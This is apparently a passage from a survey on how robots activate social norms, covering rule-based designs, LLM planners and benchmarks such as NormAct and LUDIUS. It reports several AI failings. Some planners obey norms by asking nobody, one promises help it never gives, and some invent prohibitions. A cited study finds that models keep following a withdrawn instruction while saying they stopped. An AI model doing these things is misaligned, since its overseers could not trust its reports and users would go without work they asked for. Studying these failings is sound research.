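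Kammler and colleagues propose a version of constant checking that takes less computation. Their agent keeps a short description of its context, including the active norms, and an acceptable range for each relevant quantity. Before acting, it compares the current values with these ranges, and it reconsiders its stored plan only if a value is out of range. If an unexpected norm applies and the agent won't break it, the agent looks for another action that serves the same purpose, then for a new plan. If it finds neither, it gives up the goal.

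They left the implementation to later work. Their method of choosing what to monitor could make a robot in the hall miss a relevant change, because the agent decides what is relevant mainly from its goal. A robot whose goal is to clear plates would monitor plates, tables and the space on its tray, and none of these changes when the woman stands up. The designers would have to make the robot always monitor some other things too, such as whether one person is addressing everyone else.

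Once the robot has updated its active norms, the norm of silence stops it from calling out. The prescription to clear plates still holds, but stacking them would be noisy, so the robot postpones that goal and moves out of people's line of sight. At 13:05 the diners raise their glasses and start talking again. The norm of silence deactivates, and the robot returns to the plates. Before it makes the delayed announcement, it should check that there is still some soup.

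### A robot that revises its errand

Ribino and Lodato describe a robot that adds and removes planned actions as the social situation changes. In *Handling robot sociality*, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino (2018) tested the design on a simulated Nao, a small humanoid. The robot has to post a packet for its owner. It plans to go to the post office, sit down if there is a free chair, wait, stand up and talk to the clerk. It also has the lasting goal of being social, served by three norms: greet people, apologise after bumping into somebody, and give up its seat to an elderly person.

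When a norm's condition becomes true, the software converts the norm into an ordinary goal and changes the plan. If the robot bumps into somebody on the way to the chair, it adds an apology to the plan before the remaining steps. If an elderly person arrives while the robot is seated, it puts "stand up" ahead of "wait".

The evaluation consists of four scripted scenarios: one with no relevant event, one with a bump, one with an elderly person, and one with both. The researchers entered the events by hand, so the robot never had to perceive them. They report no measurements and no trial with people. The scenarios show that the software can revise a plan during an errand, but not that it would do so at the right time in a real post office. Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues had earlier built explicit norms into both planning and execution, and tested a full implementation in a realistic scenario.

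The norm about giving up a seat has a badly chosen condition. In the code, it applies whenever an elderly person is present and the robot is sitting, without checking whether the person needs a seat or whether other chairs are free. Obeying the norm also deactivates it, because the robot is no longer sitting. If the person preferred to stand, a robot that always took a free chair could repeatedly sit down, notice the person and get up. The norm should stay active until the person has sat down or left.

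Norms can also switch off when people are rude to the robot. The robot expects a greeting in return for its own and thanks for its help. Each missing response lowers a counter, and when the counter reaches zero, the robot drops the goal of being social and ignores every norm that serves it. In an example from Ribino and colleagues, a robot stops apologising because people no longer return its greetings. They infer that the community does not value politeness, but a few silent people are poor evidence of this. At a memorial service, where hardly anyone would greet a robot, it could stop apologising to mourners it bumped into within minutes of arriving.

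### Interruptions and contexts within contexts

Suppose a visitor collapses in the reading room. The robot has to call for help loudly, and twenty minutes later, when the ambulance has left and people have gone back to their books, it has to be quiet again. The lasting goals in Ribino and colleagues' design have conditions that can handle this. Leaving out some detail, such a goal is active when

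$$\text{trigger} \wedge \neg\,\text{suspend} \wedge \neg\,\text{drop}$$

The goal of keeping the room quiet could be triggered when the robot is in the reading room, suspended during an emergency, and dropped once the library has closed. When the emergency ends, the goal becomes active again without further steps. If the robot had instead deleted the norm and could restore it only on entering the room, it would stay loud until it left and came back.

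Suspending a goal also suspends every norm that serves it, including some that may still be needed. An emergency justifies raising one's voice, but not photographing the patient or blocking the aisle, and keeping the aisle clear matters more than usual when paramedics are on their way. Designers should therefore attach suspending conditions to individual norms.

After the interruption, the robot can also use its earlier set of norms as a first guess, but it has to check each norm's conditions again. If the visitor collapsed at ten to six and the library closed at six, the old set would have the robot whispering after closing, when quiet is no longer needed. The robot also has to check whether its errand is still needed, since the person who asked for the newspaper may have gone home.

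In a nested context, unlike an interruption, the outer context's norms continue to apply. Malle, Rosen and their co-authors describe a hospital robot that learns to be quiet in a patient's room, and later learns to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself when it delivers medication. They say these norms only appear to contradict each other. They would store "patient's room, and the patient asks a question" as a variant of the broader context, with most of the same norms. Each context's norm set would be a separate decision process, and the robot would move from one to the next as it worked. They had not yet tested the full model.

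The robot should keep both the norm about questions and the norm of quiet active, and answer softly. If the first norm replaced the second, the robot would answer at full volume. An inner norm should override an outer one only if no action satisfies both, as when somebody has to shout for a doctor.

### Stopping norms from flickering

Evidence about a context is rarely steady. Suppose the robot estimates the probability of a memorial speech every ten seconds and gets 0.14, 0.18, 0.15, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.17. With the costs used earlier for the hall, the norm of silence should be active when the probability is above 1/6, or about 0.167. The norm would switch on or off five times in less than a minute, and the robot might start a sentence, stop and start again.

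Models that treat the world as fully known are especially prone to abrupt changes in which norms are active. In Ribino and colleagues' design, anything missing from the robot's current description of the world counts as false. If a diner walks in front of the camera and hides the speaker for a second, the robot treats the speech as over. Criado and colleagues' model grades each norm's relevance, which avoids these jumps, but the robot must still make a yes-or-no decision about speaking.

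The usual engineering solution is to have two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The norm could switch on above 0.167 but switch off only below 0.08. With the six estimates above, it would switch on at the second one and stay on. The acceptable ranges that Kammler and colleagues use could serve the same purpose if designers made them wide enough. With two thresholds, the robot would sometimes stay quiet needlessly. At a probability of 0.10, staying quiet has an expected loss of 1.8 and speaking has an expected loss of 1, so waiting adds 0.8, which is small compared with the loss of 10 for interrupting a speech.

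Averaging the last six estimates also works better than one might expect. If the estimate jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 when the speech begins, the average reaches 0.19 at once and the robot falls silent. When the estimate drops back to 0.05, the average takes a minute to fall below the threshold. The norm therefore switches on quickly and off slowly, which is right when speaking out of turn is worse than staying silent needlessly. A norm with a threshold of 0.8 would take six readings to switch on. That delay suits a norm that is disruptive to follow needlessly, such as stopping a meal halfway through.

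A separate end condition, such as "tea is served", prevents flickering altogether, but the robot may miss the event, or the family may decide not to have tea. The designers could add a time limit from the booking calendar, after which the robot checks the hall again instead of assuming the service is still going on.

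## Norm activation in robots run by language models

The designs described so far all have a step that switches a norm on, in which the robot matches a rule's conditions, names a context or compares an activation with a threshold. A robot run by a vision-language model has no such step. The model takes in a camera image, an instruction and some background text, and writes a plan. If the model plans to wait in the corridor until the eulogy is over, the norm of silence has probably influenced the plan, but the robot's designers can't print a list of the norms that were active.

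### Where the norms are

Norms can reach the planner in three ways. The model learns many of them in training, from text in which people describe norms, argue about them and complain about those who break them. These norms are somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Designers can also write norms into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Finally, a program can search a collection, such as NormBank or a record of past conversations, and add what it finds to the prompt.

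A robot at the community centre would need norms from the model's training, the prompt and a search of past remarks. Any current model has presumably learned in training that people shouldn't talk over a eulogy. No model could have learned that the centre's chess club doesn't mind interruptions, so the staff would have to write that into the prompt. If a volunteer mentioned in March that the blue cups belong to the bowls club, the search program would have to find that remark in June.

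Norms stored in a model's weights are the hardest to inspect or correct, because no single entry corresponds to "keep quiet". They may also be easier for a model to apply in conversation than to camera images. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EgoNormia*, point out that web data contain few examples of norms at work in physical settings. Visible norms also rarely appear in ordinary photographs, so images found by searching make up only 7.2% of *NormViz* (2026), a test of such norms from many countries.

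Staff can read and edit the norms in a prompt, but the model still has to connect them with what the camera shows. If the system searches for norms to retrieve, it may also return the wrong ones.

Researchers have to infer from a planner's behaviour which norms were active. The planner's own explanation is a poor guide because, as Zhao and colleagues note, a planner can describe a norm and then choose an action that breaks it. A better method is to keep the scene fixed and change only the hints in the prompt. If a hint makes the planner follow a norm that it otherwise breaks, the planner was already able to follow that norm.

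### Norms that nobody mentions

Zhao and colleagues used this method in NormAct, published in June 2026. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In each scene, the planner has an ordinary goal that it can reach with or without breaking a norm the instruction doesn't mention. In one task, the planner has to get to a bin across a road with a crosswalk in view. In others, it has to collect a toy from a pickup point where people are queueing, or eat bread and then wash the bowl.

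The planner receives an image of the scene from the robot's position and a second image that numbers every object. It chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to somebody or waiting, and has up to three rounds to plan and act. The researchers score separately whether the robot achieves the goal and whether it follows the norm. They count a violation on the way even if the robot ends up in the right place. Every scene has a known solution that satisfies both the goal and the norm.

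In the test, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) each planned every scene once with the goal alone, once with a hint about the general category of norm, and once with the exact rule. For the road scene, the hint was "Please follow traffic rules" and the rule was to use the crosswalk.

| Added to the goal | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.7% | 20.3% |
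| The category of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

With nothing added, the planners reached 67.4% of their goals but followed only 24.7% of the norms. In 779 of these 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The category hint "Please follow traffic rules" doesn't mention a crosswalk, so it can only help a planner that already has the crosswalk norm in its weights. The rise from 24.7% to 43.9% is therefore good evidence that the planners had stored many norms they weren't using.

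It is less clear whether those norms were inactive or outweighed. The planner may have retrieved the norm, given it a low priority, and raised the priority when the hint showed that somebody cared. Zhao and colleagues had a language model label the cause of each failure. Failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without a hint to 12.5% with the exact rule, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These figures suggest that inactivity was the bigger problem without a hint, but the labels are rough. A human checker who could see the model's labels agreed with 97 of 120.

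### Differences between tasks

The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Norm | Goal alone | Category hint | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way to somebody in your path | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the bowl after eating | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
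| Cross at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

Without prompting, the planners never put the mop back or washed the bowl. Both norms require another step after the robot has reached its goal, so a planner that stops at the goal can't follow them. At the community centre, the same kind of planner might set out the chairs for a meeting and leave the trolley in the aisle.

In the crosswalk case, by contrast, stating the exact rule hardly helped, so the main problem can't have been an inactive norm. The planners may have had trouble turning the rule into a route, since they had to plan a detour from a single picture.

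A hint can also do harm, as with the rule against interrupting people. In that task, the planner has to ask for directions while two people are talking and a third is free. Giving the planner the exact rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner also asked somebody fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Some planners apparently obeyed the norm by asking nobody.

The scoring can count a planner as compliant when it does nothing. For example, a planner respects a friend's belongings as long as it never picks anything up. Without a hint, planners complied in 56.0% of trials of that task, but they complied and also asked for the drink they were supposed to get in only 34.0%. Inaction doesn't show that a norm is active, just as silence at a memorial service doesn't show it in a robot with a broken loudspeaker, so the figure for norm and goal together is more trustworthy.

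Some of the norms are also open to dispute. In the bedroom task, a friend asks the robot to find a ball, which is visible through an open bedroom door. Under the norm, the robot should tell the friend where the ball is instead of going in to fetch it. Some people would probably take the friend's request as permission to go in. Zhao and colleagues don't report how people do on the test, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to norms that people wouldn't follow either.

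### Describing the scene and retrieving norms

Zhao and colleagues then tried three more kinds of help with one planner, Gemini 3 Pro:

| Added to the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| The category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
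| Five norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The descriptions stated facts, such as that several people were standing in a line near the pickup point. They tripled compliance without stating the norm. With the norms from NormBank, compliance rose by only about 16 scenes out of 550, which could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planners have more trouble finding the relevant evidence in a scene than accessing general norms.

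The descriptions don't quite prove this, because the people who wrote them knew the norm. They picked the queue or the running tap out of everything in the picture, and picking out that cue is a large part of activating the norm. Some descriptions also went beyond the facts, such as the one for the bedroom, which included an instruction to consider whether to go in even though the door was open. A fairer comparison would use descriptions of the same length by someone who didn't know what was being tested. Still, the result shows that Gemini could usually supply the norm itself once it was directed to the right part of the scene. In terms of feature-first activation, the link from the cue to the norm worked, and the planner's weakness was in picking out the cue.

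The NormBank result may have occurred because the search returned irrelevant norms or because Gemini did not follow relevant ones. Nobody checked whether the returned norms were relevant, but the first explanation seems more likely because Gemini followed 70.4% of norms when given the right rule. The search used the instruction, the location and a list of visible objects. The list did not mark the queue as more important than a lamp post, so the search program had the same difficulty as the planner.

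The small model, NormPredictor, takes the picture and the goal as input and writes a short hint for the planner. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%. When the researchers withheld the picture from NormPredictor but not from Gemini, compliance fell to 36.7%, and the planner satisfied both the norm and the goal in only 15.8% of scenes.

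This design is promising, but the test favoured NormPredictor, which the researchers had trained on 1,100 generated pictures of the same eleven tasks. It only had to recognise which of eleven familiar norms applied. A correct hint also didn't guarantee correct behaviour. For the private bedroom, NormPredictor named the right norm in 94% of scenes, but Gemini satisfied both the norm and the goal in only 16%.

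### When retrieval does help

Retrieval looks better in other tests. EgoNormia consists of 1,853 multiple-choice questions about short first-person videos of everyday life. The model chooses the most appropriate next action out of five, and then the best justification. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the original tests, getting both answers right on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people.

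Rezaei and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the five most similar situations from the rest of the collection when it answered new questions, which raised its score from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five random situations raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the situations' similarity. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) likewise found that adding social knowledge consistently improved models' judgements of possible robot behaviours in 2,035 mostly synthetic scenes.

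These results don't contradict NormAct. The situations given to GPT-4o came from the same collection as the questions, so they matched the questions far better than a general norm about a road or a kitchen would. Both tests also include a direct question about what would be appropriate, which works like a category hint. A planner in NormAct has to recall the norm without that hint while working on another task.

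EgoNormia and NormAct both suggest that models often see the relevant thing but fail to treat it as relevant. In EgoNormia, Rezaei and colleagues examined models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to norms and less than 25% to perception, meaning failures to see what is there. If a planner sees five people in a line but sends the robot past them to the counter, it has missed what the line means, which doesn't count as a perception error.

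The 53.7% is out of date because much stronger models have since appeared, and some answers may have been wrongly counted as errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRA* that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the official answer concerned cleaning up afterwards and left out the immediate danger from the mower. Two annotators working independently on the new clips in *NoRA* had an agreement of 0.91 on the reasons that mattered but only 0.61 on the single best action, so people can evidently agree on which norms apply and still choose different actions.

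*NoRA* requires models to come up with possible actions themselves, rather than choose from a list, and to link each action to facts and reasons. Li, Ma and colleagues tested twelve models, which often found plausible actions and the right facts but attached the wrong reasons to the actions. This matters for activation because a robot that does the right thing for the wrong reason is likely to act wrongly when the scene changes. For example, a robot that waits outside the memorial service because the doorway is crowded will go in and announce lunch as soon as the doorway clears.

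### House rules in the prompt

In LUDIUS, published in November 2026, the robot doesn't have to guess the rules of the house. Kim and colleagues put them in the prompt, and the model then controls a robot in a simulated home for a few minutes at a time. One of the test's six parts follows a family through the Korean New Year and consists of 100 episodes about the family's own customs:

| Model | Episodes passed |
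|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 72% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 37% |

The robot can't pass the test by doing nothing or refusing a request. Under one example household rule, nobody may use speakers after ten at night, but the television may run silently with captions. If a resident asks for the news at ten past eleven, the robot has to turn on the picture and captions and leave the sound off.

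The test with reversed customs, mentioned earlier, is the best evidence that the models were using the rules in the prompt and not similar norms from their training. Kim and colleagues ran it on eleven episodes with seven models, and the models still passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed with the original customs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used both hands to give an elder something when the prompt gave that as the custom, and one hand when the prompt said the opposite. The one failure came from Gemini 4 Argon, which used up its permitted calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

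The result applies only to models that could already manage the episode, and the reversed customs were fairly harmless. Models might be less likely to follow a rule that went against a norm people take more seriously, such as one telling the robot to talk during a eulogy. Still, it's encouraging for staff at the community centre that a sentence in the prompt can override a custom learned in training.

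A robot can still fail when the rule is active. In one episode, a woman named Emma wants something filling before an exam. The house rules forbid eating seaweed soup before an exam, and her grandmother has said that everyone may now share the rice cakes from the family's ceremony. Kim and colleagues describe eight runs, in which the robot always steered Emma away from the soup but gave her the rice cakes only four times. GPT-6 Astra promised her the rice cakes and never fetched them. GPT-5.6 Sol offered her a meal of rice, then found that there was no cooked rice. Kimi K3 and a smaller model withheld the rice cakes because they still treated the ceremony food as off limits.

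### Norms from earlier conversations

The grandmother had given her permission in an earlier conversation, so the robot had to look it up. LUDIUS stores such remarks as short facts, and each search returns ten of them. Five are the closest matches to the query. The other five are chosen by similarity with a bonus for recent facts, which shrinks to less than a seventh of its original size after a day. While setting up the system, Kim and colleagues found that this mixture retrieved a needed fact more often than similarity alone.

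Recency caused trouble in the earlier example of the robot that offered coffee in the reading room, but it is more useful here. It depends on when somebody said something, not on how often the robot has done something, and a recent remark often replaces an older one. Half of the list also doesn't depend on recency, so recent remarks can't fill the whole list.

A model can miss a stored norm because it doesn't search its memory. In another episode, Arthur says he has his towel and is going to wash, but he is holding the blue towel, which Margaret wants to keep for guests. Nothing in his remark suggests there is a norm to look up. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 told him about the towel, while GPT-5.6 Sol replied "All right, Arthur." Across all the episodes, GPT-4o and most of the open models searched their memory about a third of the time or less. The other frontier models did so about two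 thirds of the time or more.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in three households. Its average pass rate was 77.4% when it searched a memory of extracted facts and 67.0% when it read the full text of every earlier scene. Retrieval can therefore work well when the collection is small and concerns the people in the room.

LUDIUS is limited because its residents are simulated, the robot gets still pictures instead of video, and the edition on customs covers a single family. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that changing this family's rules doesn't show that the models would adapt to other households or cultures. The test also doesn't show how the models would handle a prompt with hundreds of rules, only a few of which mattered at any moment.

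### Norms that only the locals know

Some norms are in neither the weights nor the prompt. In NormGym, also from November 2026 and described earlier, a newcomer has to learn such a norm from the red crosses that mark violations. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns, so that no model could have learned them in training. After practising in a simulated café, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without any violations. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't pass by luck.

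Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 55.3% in the same café, and its score fell only to 51.3% in places it hadn't seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0% in the café. The tasks were easy, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them if violations aren't counted.

The comparison with people needs care. Li and colleagues report a human score of 88.0%, but this is the best performance for each norm, not the average. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a set of 25, so there were about four attempts per norm and only the best one counted. If every attempt had either succeeded or failed completely, people who succeeded 41% of the time would have produced the same figure:

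$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^4 \approx 0.88$$

The score shows that people can solve the tasks, as the researchers wanted to establish, but not that a typical person does better than Claude Opus 5.

People and models differ more clearly in how they learn. Most people said they relied on watching others, or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their beliefs about the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and seeing the red cross.

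Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave the other agents an additional habit unrelated to the norm, such as all using the same exit. GPT-5.6 Sol still passed every episode for six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

Models also tend to infer too many norms. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it worked out the correct shape of a queue but also invented areas that nobody was supposed to enter. A robot that learned the community centre's norms this way might queue properly but avoid parts of the floor that it is allowed to cross.

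The researchers trained a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were permitted. Training raised its success rate on new norms of a similar kind from zero to only 13.7%, and the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

The simulation is harder than a real building in one way and easier in another. A robot in a new café could guess most of the norms from other cafés, but NormGym deliberately rules this out. The simulation is easier because a red cross appears as soon as somebody breaks a norm. Real people rarely give such immediate and clear feedback. They may frown, or say nothing and complain to the manager later.

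### How the three results fit together

LUDIUS and NormGym count an episode as a success only if the robot follows the norm and completes its task. The comparable figure from NormAct is therefore the 20.3% of trials in which the planner did both.

| Test | Where the norm is | What the robot has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAct, goal alone | In the weights | Notice that the scene calls for the norm | 20.3% |
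| LUDIUS, family customs | In the prompt | Apply the norm to the scene | 77–87% |
| NormGym | In other agents' behaviour | Learn the norm, then apply it | Up to 55.3% |

The robots did better when someone had already selected the norm for them than when they had to find it themselves. The most reliable evidence comes from comparisons within each test, where the models and tasks stay the same. Stating the rule raised the success rate from 20.3% to 50.6% in NormAct, and from 44.0% to 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym.

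Comparisons between the tests are less reliable because none of the three planners in NormAct was used in either of the other tests, and all three have since been superseded. GPT-4o's score of 37% in LUDIUS shows how much difference the model can make even when the rules are in the prompt. Some of the gap between 20.3% and 87% must be due to newer models, but measuring how much would require running those models on NormAct without hints.

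LUDIUS suggests that the problem persists. Kim and colleagues looked at episodes where current frontier models had pursued an entirely wrong goal in the three ordinary households. These errors were most common in four of the fifteen skills tested, including following norms and stepping in without being asked.

The easiest precaution for the community centre is to write the local norms into the prompt and say when each one applies. A standing reminder to consider what the people present expect would probably help too, although the hints in NormAct were more specific. The designers could also have the model list what matters to the people in the scene before it plans. NormPredictor's results give some reason to expect this would work, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a planner can write useful hints for itself.

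A few norms may be too important to leave to the language model. *EvoPlan* (2026) keeps norms outside the model. The system infers unstated norms, such as stopping at red lights or keeping a distance from people, from records of earlier robot operations and turns them into an explicit constraint on the robot's movement. A language model proposes a plan, and other software checks it and sends it back for repair until it is acceptable.

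Such a constraint applies whether or not the model would have generated the norm itself. It suits norms with measurable conditions, such as keeping a metre away from people in the aisle. A constraint for when a club lunch turns into a memorial would be harder to write. Records of what robots did also can't distinguish norms from habits. If the robot has always gone round the left side of the hall because the right-hand door used to stick, the system might infer that a norm requires it to go left.

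## Missed, spurious and stale activations

A robot's set of active norms can be wrong in three ways, whether the robot follows a list of rules or runs on a language model. In a missed activation, a norm applies but the robot hasn't activated it. In a spurious activation, the robot activates a norm that doesn't apply and didn't apply just before. In a stale activation, the robot correctly activated a norm but keeps it active after the context has changed.

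| Error | Norm applies now | Norm is active | Norm applied when the robot activated it | At the community centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Yes | No | – | The robot talks through a memorial service |
| Spurious | No | Yes | No | In the kitchen, it won't hand the cook a bread knife, because the staff ban knives in the hall |
| Stale | No | Yes | Yes | It whispers to café customers after leaving the reading room |

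Spurious and stale activations look the same at any single moment, so an observer needs to know where the robot has been. When the robot whispers in the café, it might still be following the reading room's norm of quiet, or the shelf of cookery books might have activated that norm. The staff could tell which by sending the robot into the café from the kitchen. If it still whispers, the activation is spurious, and the link from shelves to quiet needs a narrower condition. If it whispers only after visits to the reading room, the activation is stale, and either the norm needs a better end condition or the robot needs to update its norms more often.

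The definitions, if taken literally, are too strict about early activation. If a robot activates "keep quiet" ten seconds before it reaches the reading room, those ten seconds count as a spurious activation, even though its designers want this behavior. Testers should allow a short margin before a norm starts to apply.

### What an observer notices

A robot that misses a prohibition does something people can see or hear, such as announcing lunch during a eulogy, but one that misses a prescription does nothing. If it stands beside a closed door as a late mourner arrives with a wreath in both arms, the mourner can't tell whether it failed to activate a norm, is waiting for an instruction or has a flat battery. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, noticed that people's failures to act are also harder to detect than their wrong actions. If somebody forgets both the action and the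 intention, there is little to alert them or anyone watching.

The pattern reverses when a norm is wrongly active. A spurious prescription makes the robot do something odd, such as clearing away a cup that someone is still drinking from. A spurious prohibition stops it from doing something, which people notice only if they ask for it. A robot wrongly prohibited from handing over knives could work beside the kitchen staff for weeks before anyone asked it for one.

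Visitors' complaints would therefore overrepresent missed prohibitions and spurious prescriptions. To find the other errors, testers have to set up situations where they can occur, for example by sending someone to the door with full hands or asking for the bread knife. Missed prohibitions also need such a situation, so the robot at the service should have an announcement to make.

A missed permission is easy to mistake for a spurious prohibition. A robot that hasn't activated its permission to run small errands may refuse to fetch a newspaper, just as it would if a rule forbade the errand.

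### Scoring the active set

Suppose the robot has 40 stored norms, eight of which apply at a memorial service, and it mistakes the service for a public lecture. It activates ten lecture norms. Six of them, such as not walking in front of the speaker, also apply at the service. The robot misses the other two that apply, the ban on photographing people and the duty to hold the door for those who leave early. It also activates four norms that don't apply: to photograph the speaker for the newsletter, ask latecomers for tickets, hand out feedback forms and warn the speaker when time is running out.

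One misreading caused two missed activations and four spurious ones. If the hall really had hosted a lecture that morning and the robot had overlooked the change, the four spurious activations would be stale instead. Either way, all six errors have one cause, so they are much weaker evidence about the robot's general reliability than six errors on separate occasions.

Two common scores describe the active set. Recall is the share of applicable norms that are active, and precision is the share of active norms that apply:

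$$\text{recall} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.6$$

A robot could get perfect recall by activating all 40 norms, or perfect precision by activating only one norm it was sure of, so testers need both. They can also use d′, the measure from the picture experiments, which allows for a general tendency to activate too much or too little. The hit rate is 0.75, and the false-alarm rate is 4 out of the 32 norms that don't apply, or 0.125:

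$$d' = z(0.75) - z(0.125) \approx 0.67 + 1.15 = 1.82$$

The value of d′ depends on how many norms the robot stores. If the designers added 360 norms for swimming pools and airports, and the robot correctly left them all inactive, d′ would rise to about 3.0 even though the robot behaved no better at the service, while precision would stay at 0.6. Testers should therefore compare d′ only between robots that store the same norms.

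All three scores treat every norm as equally important. A robot that misses "don't speak aloud" gets the same recall as one that misses "stack the chairs afterwards". Staff who rated the harm of speaking at a service as 10 might rate unstacked chairs as 0.5. They could add up the costs instead:

$$C = \sum_{n\ \text{missed}} c_{\text{miss}}(n) + \sum_{n\ \text{wrongly active}} c_{\text{false}}(n)$$

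The harm from missing a norm can be very different from the harm from activating it when it doesn't apply, so the activation threshold has to vary between norms. But adding up the harm from separate errors can count the same harm twice. In the lecture example, missing the ban on photographs and wrongly activating the duty to photograph the speaker lead to the same photograph.

### Measuring delay

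Testers also need to measure how long stale activations last. Suppose the robot keeps whispering for the first 90 seconds of a 20-minute visit to the café. A tester who checks its norms halfway through the visit finds nothing wrong. Recording them throughout shows that the norm of quiet is correctly inactive for 92.5% of the visit, a high score even though the robot whispers to the first customers it meets every time.

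Researchers who build systems to recognise human activities have the same problem. Ward, Lukowicz and Gellersen (2011), in *Performance metrics for activity recognition*, showed that standard scores fail to capture timing offsets and events that a system breaks into pieces. Belcamino, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition*, used the resulting categories to score a system that recognises how a person is touching a robot. The categories carry over to norms:

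| Error in activity recognition | Equivalent for a norm |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The norm is never active while it applies (missed) |
| Insertion | The norm becomes active during a period when it doesn't apply (spurious) |
| Overfill at the end | The norm stays active after it stops applying (stale) |
| Underfill at the start | The norm activates late (missed for a while) |
| Fragmentation | The norm switches off and on while it applies |

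Belcamino and colleagues point out that how much each error matters depends on the task. They regard deletions as potentially critical when a robot must respond promptly, and fragmentation as less disruptive. But fragmentation could be just as bad for the norm of silence, because a one-second gap is long enough for the robot to start its announcement.

The simplest measure of a stale activation is the time between when a norm stops applying and when the robot deactivates it. Testers should report the median delay and how often the norm was still active when the test ended. An average would leave out the cases in which the robot never deactivated the norm, which are the worst.

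### Finding the cause

Bad behaviour can have causes other than failed activation. The robot that talks during a service may have misperceived the scene, lacked the norm, given it too little weight, or tried to comply and failed. Testers can separate these causes by replaying the scene several times with a different kind of help each time. This extends the method Zhao and colleagues used in NormAct, where planners followed far more norms with hints than without.

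| Help | At the service | In the kitchen | In the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene facts | "A woman is giving a eulogy." | "This is the kitchen, and the cook is slicing bread." | "You are now in the café." |
| The rule | "Helpers don't speak aloud at a service." | "The knife ban covers only the hall." | "The rule about whispering covers only the reading room." |
| A simpler action | "Put the lunch notice on your screen." | "Leave the knife on the counter." | "Set your speaker to normal volume." |

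If telling the robot the facts is enough to correct its behaviour, it had stored the norm and could act on it. It either misperceived the scene or detected the cue but didn't connect it to the norm, which is an activation error. A long, neutral inventory of the hall can help to show which happened. If the inventory works as well as the selected fact, the robot probably misperceived the scene. If only the selected fact works, the robot probably made an activation error.

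A robot that fails to apply a norm when it should may never have stored it, or may have stored it without activating it. If the norm is to stay silent at a memorial service, testers can ask the robot in a separate run what helpers should do there. A robot that mentions silence has stored the norm. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI assistants that store users' preferences. Adding a memory system to a small language model improved its knowledge of the preferences only modestly, but roughly doubled how often it used them.

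If the robot breaks the norm even after hearing the rule, but a simpler action works, the problem was either execution or a conflict between the norm and the robot's errand. Showing the lunch announcement on the screen could solve either problem, because the robot can finish its errand without speaking. Testers can identify the cause by cancelling the announcement. If the robot then leaves quietly, the errand had outweighed the norm. If its reversing alarm still sounds, the problem is execution.

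Each kind of help needs its own fresh run, because a rule the robot has heard stays in its memory for the next test. The tests also need a control in which the robot hears an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. Robots run by language models behave differently from one run to the next, so a few repetitions aren't enough. If the robot kept quiet in three runs out of ten without the rule and seven out of ten with it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

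Even a careful version of this test can't fully separate an inactive norm from an outweighed one, because stating the rule may also raise its priority, as it may have done in NormAct. A robot can also have two faults, in which case supplying only the facts or only the rule won't fix its behavior. Help can also succeed without addressing the cause. The robot's own account can't settle the question either, since Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, found that language models sometimes kept following a withdrawn instruction while commenting that they had stopped.

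### Evidence of missed activations

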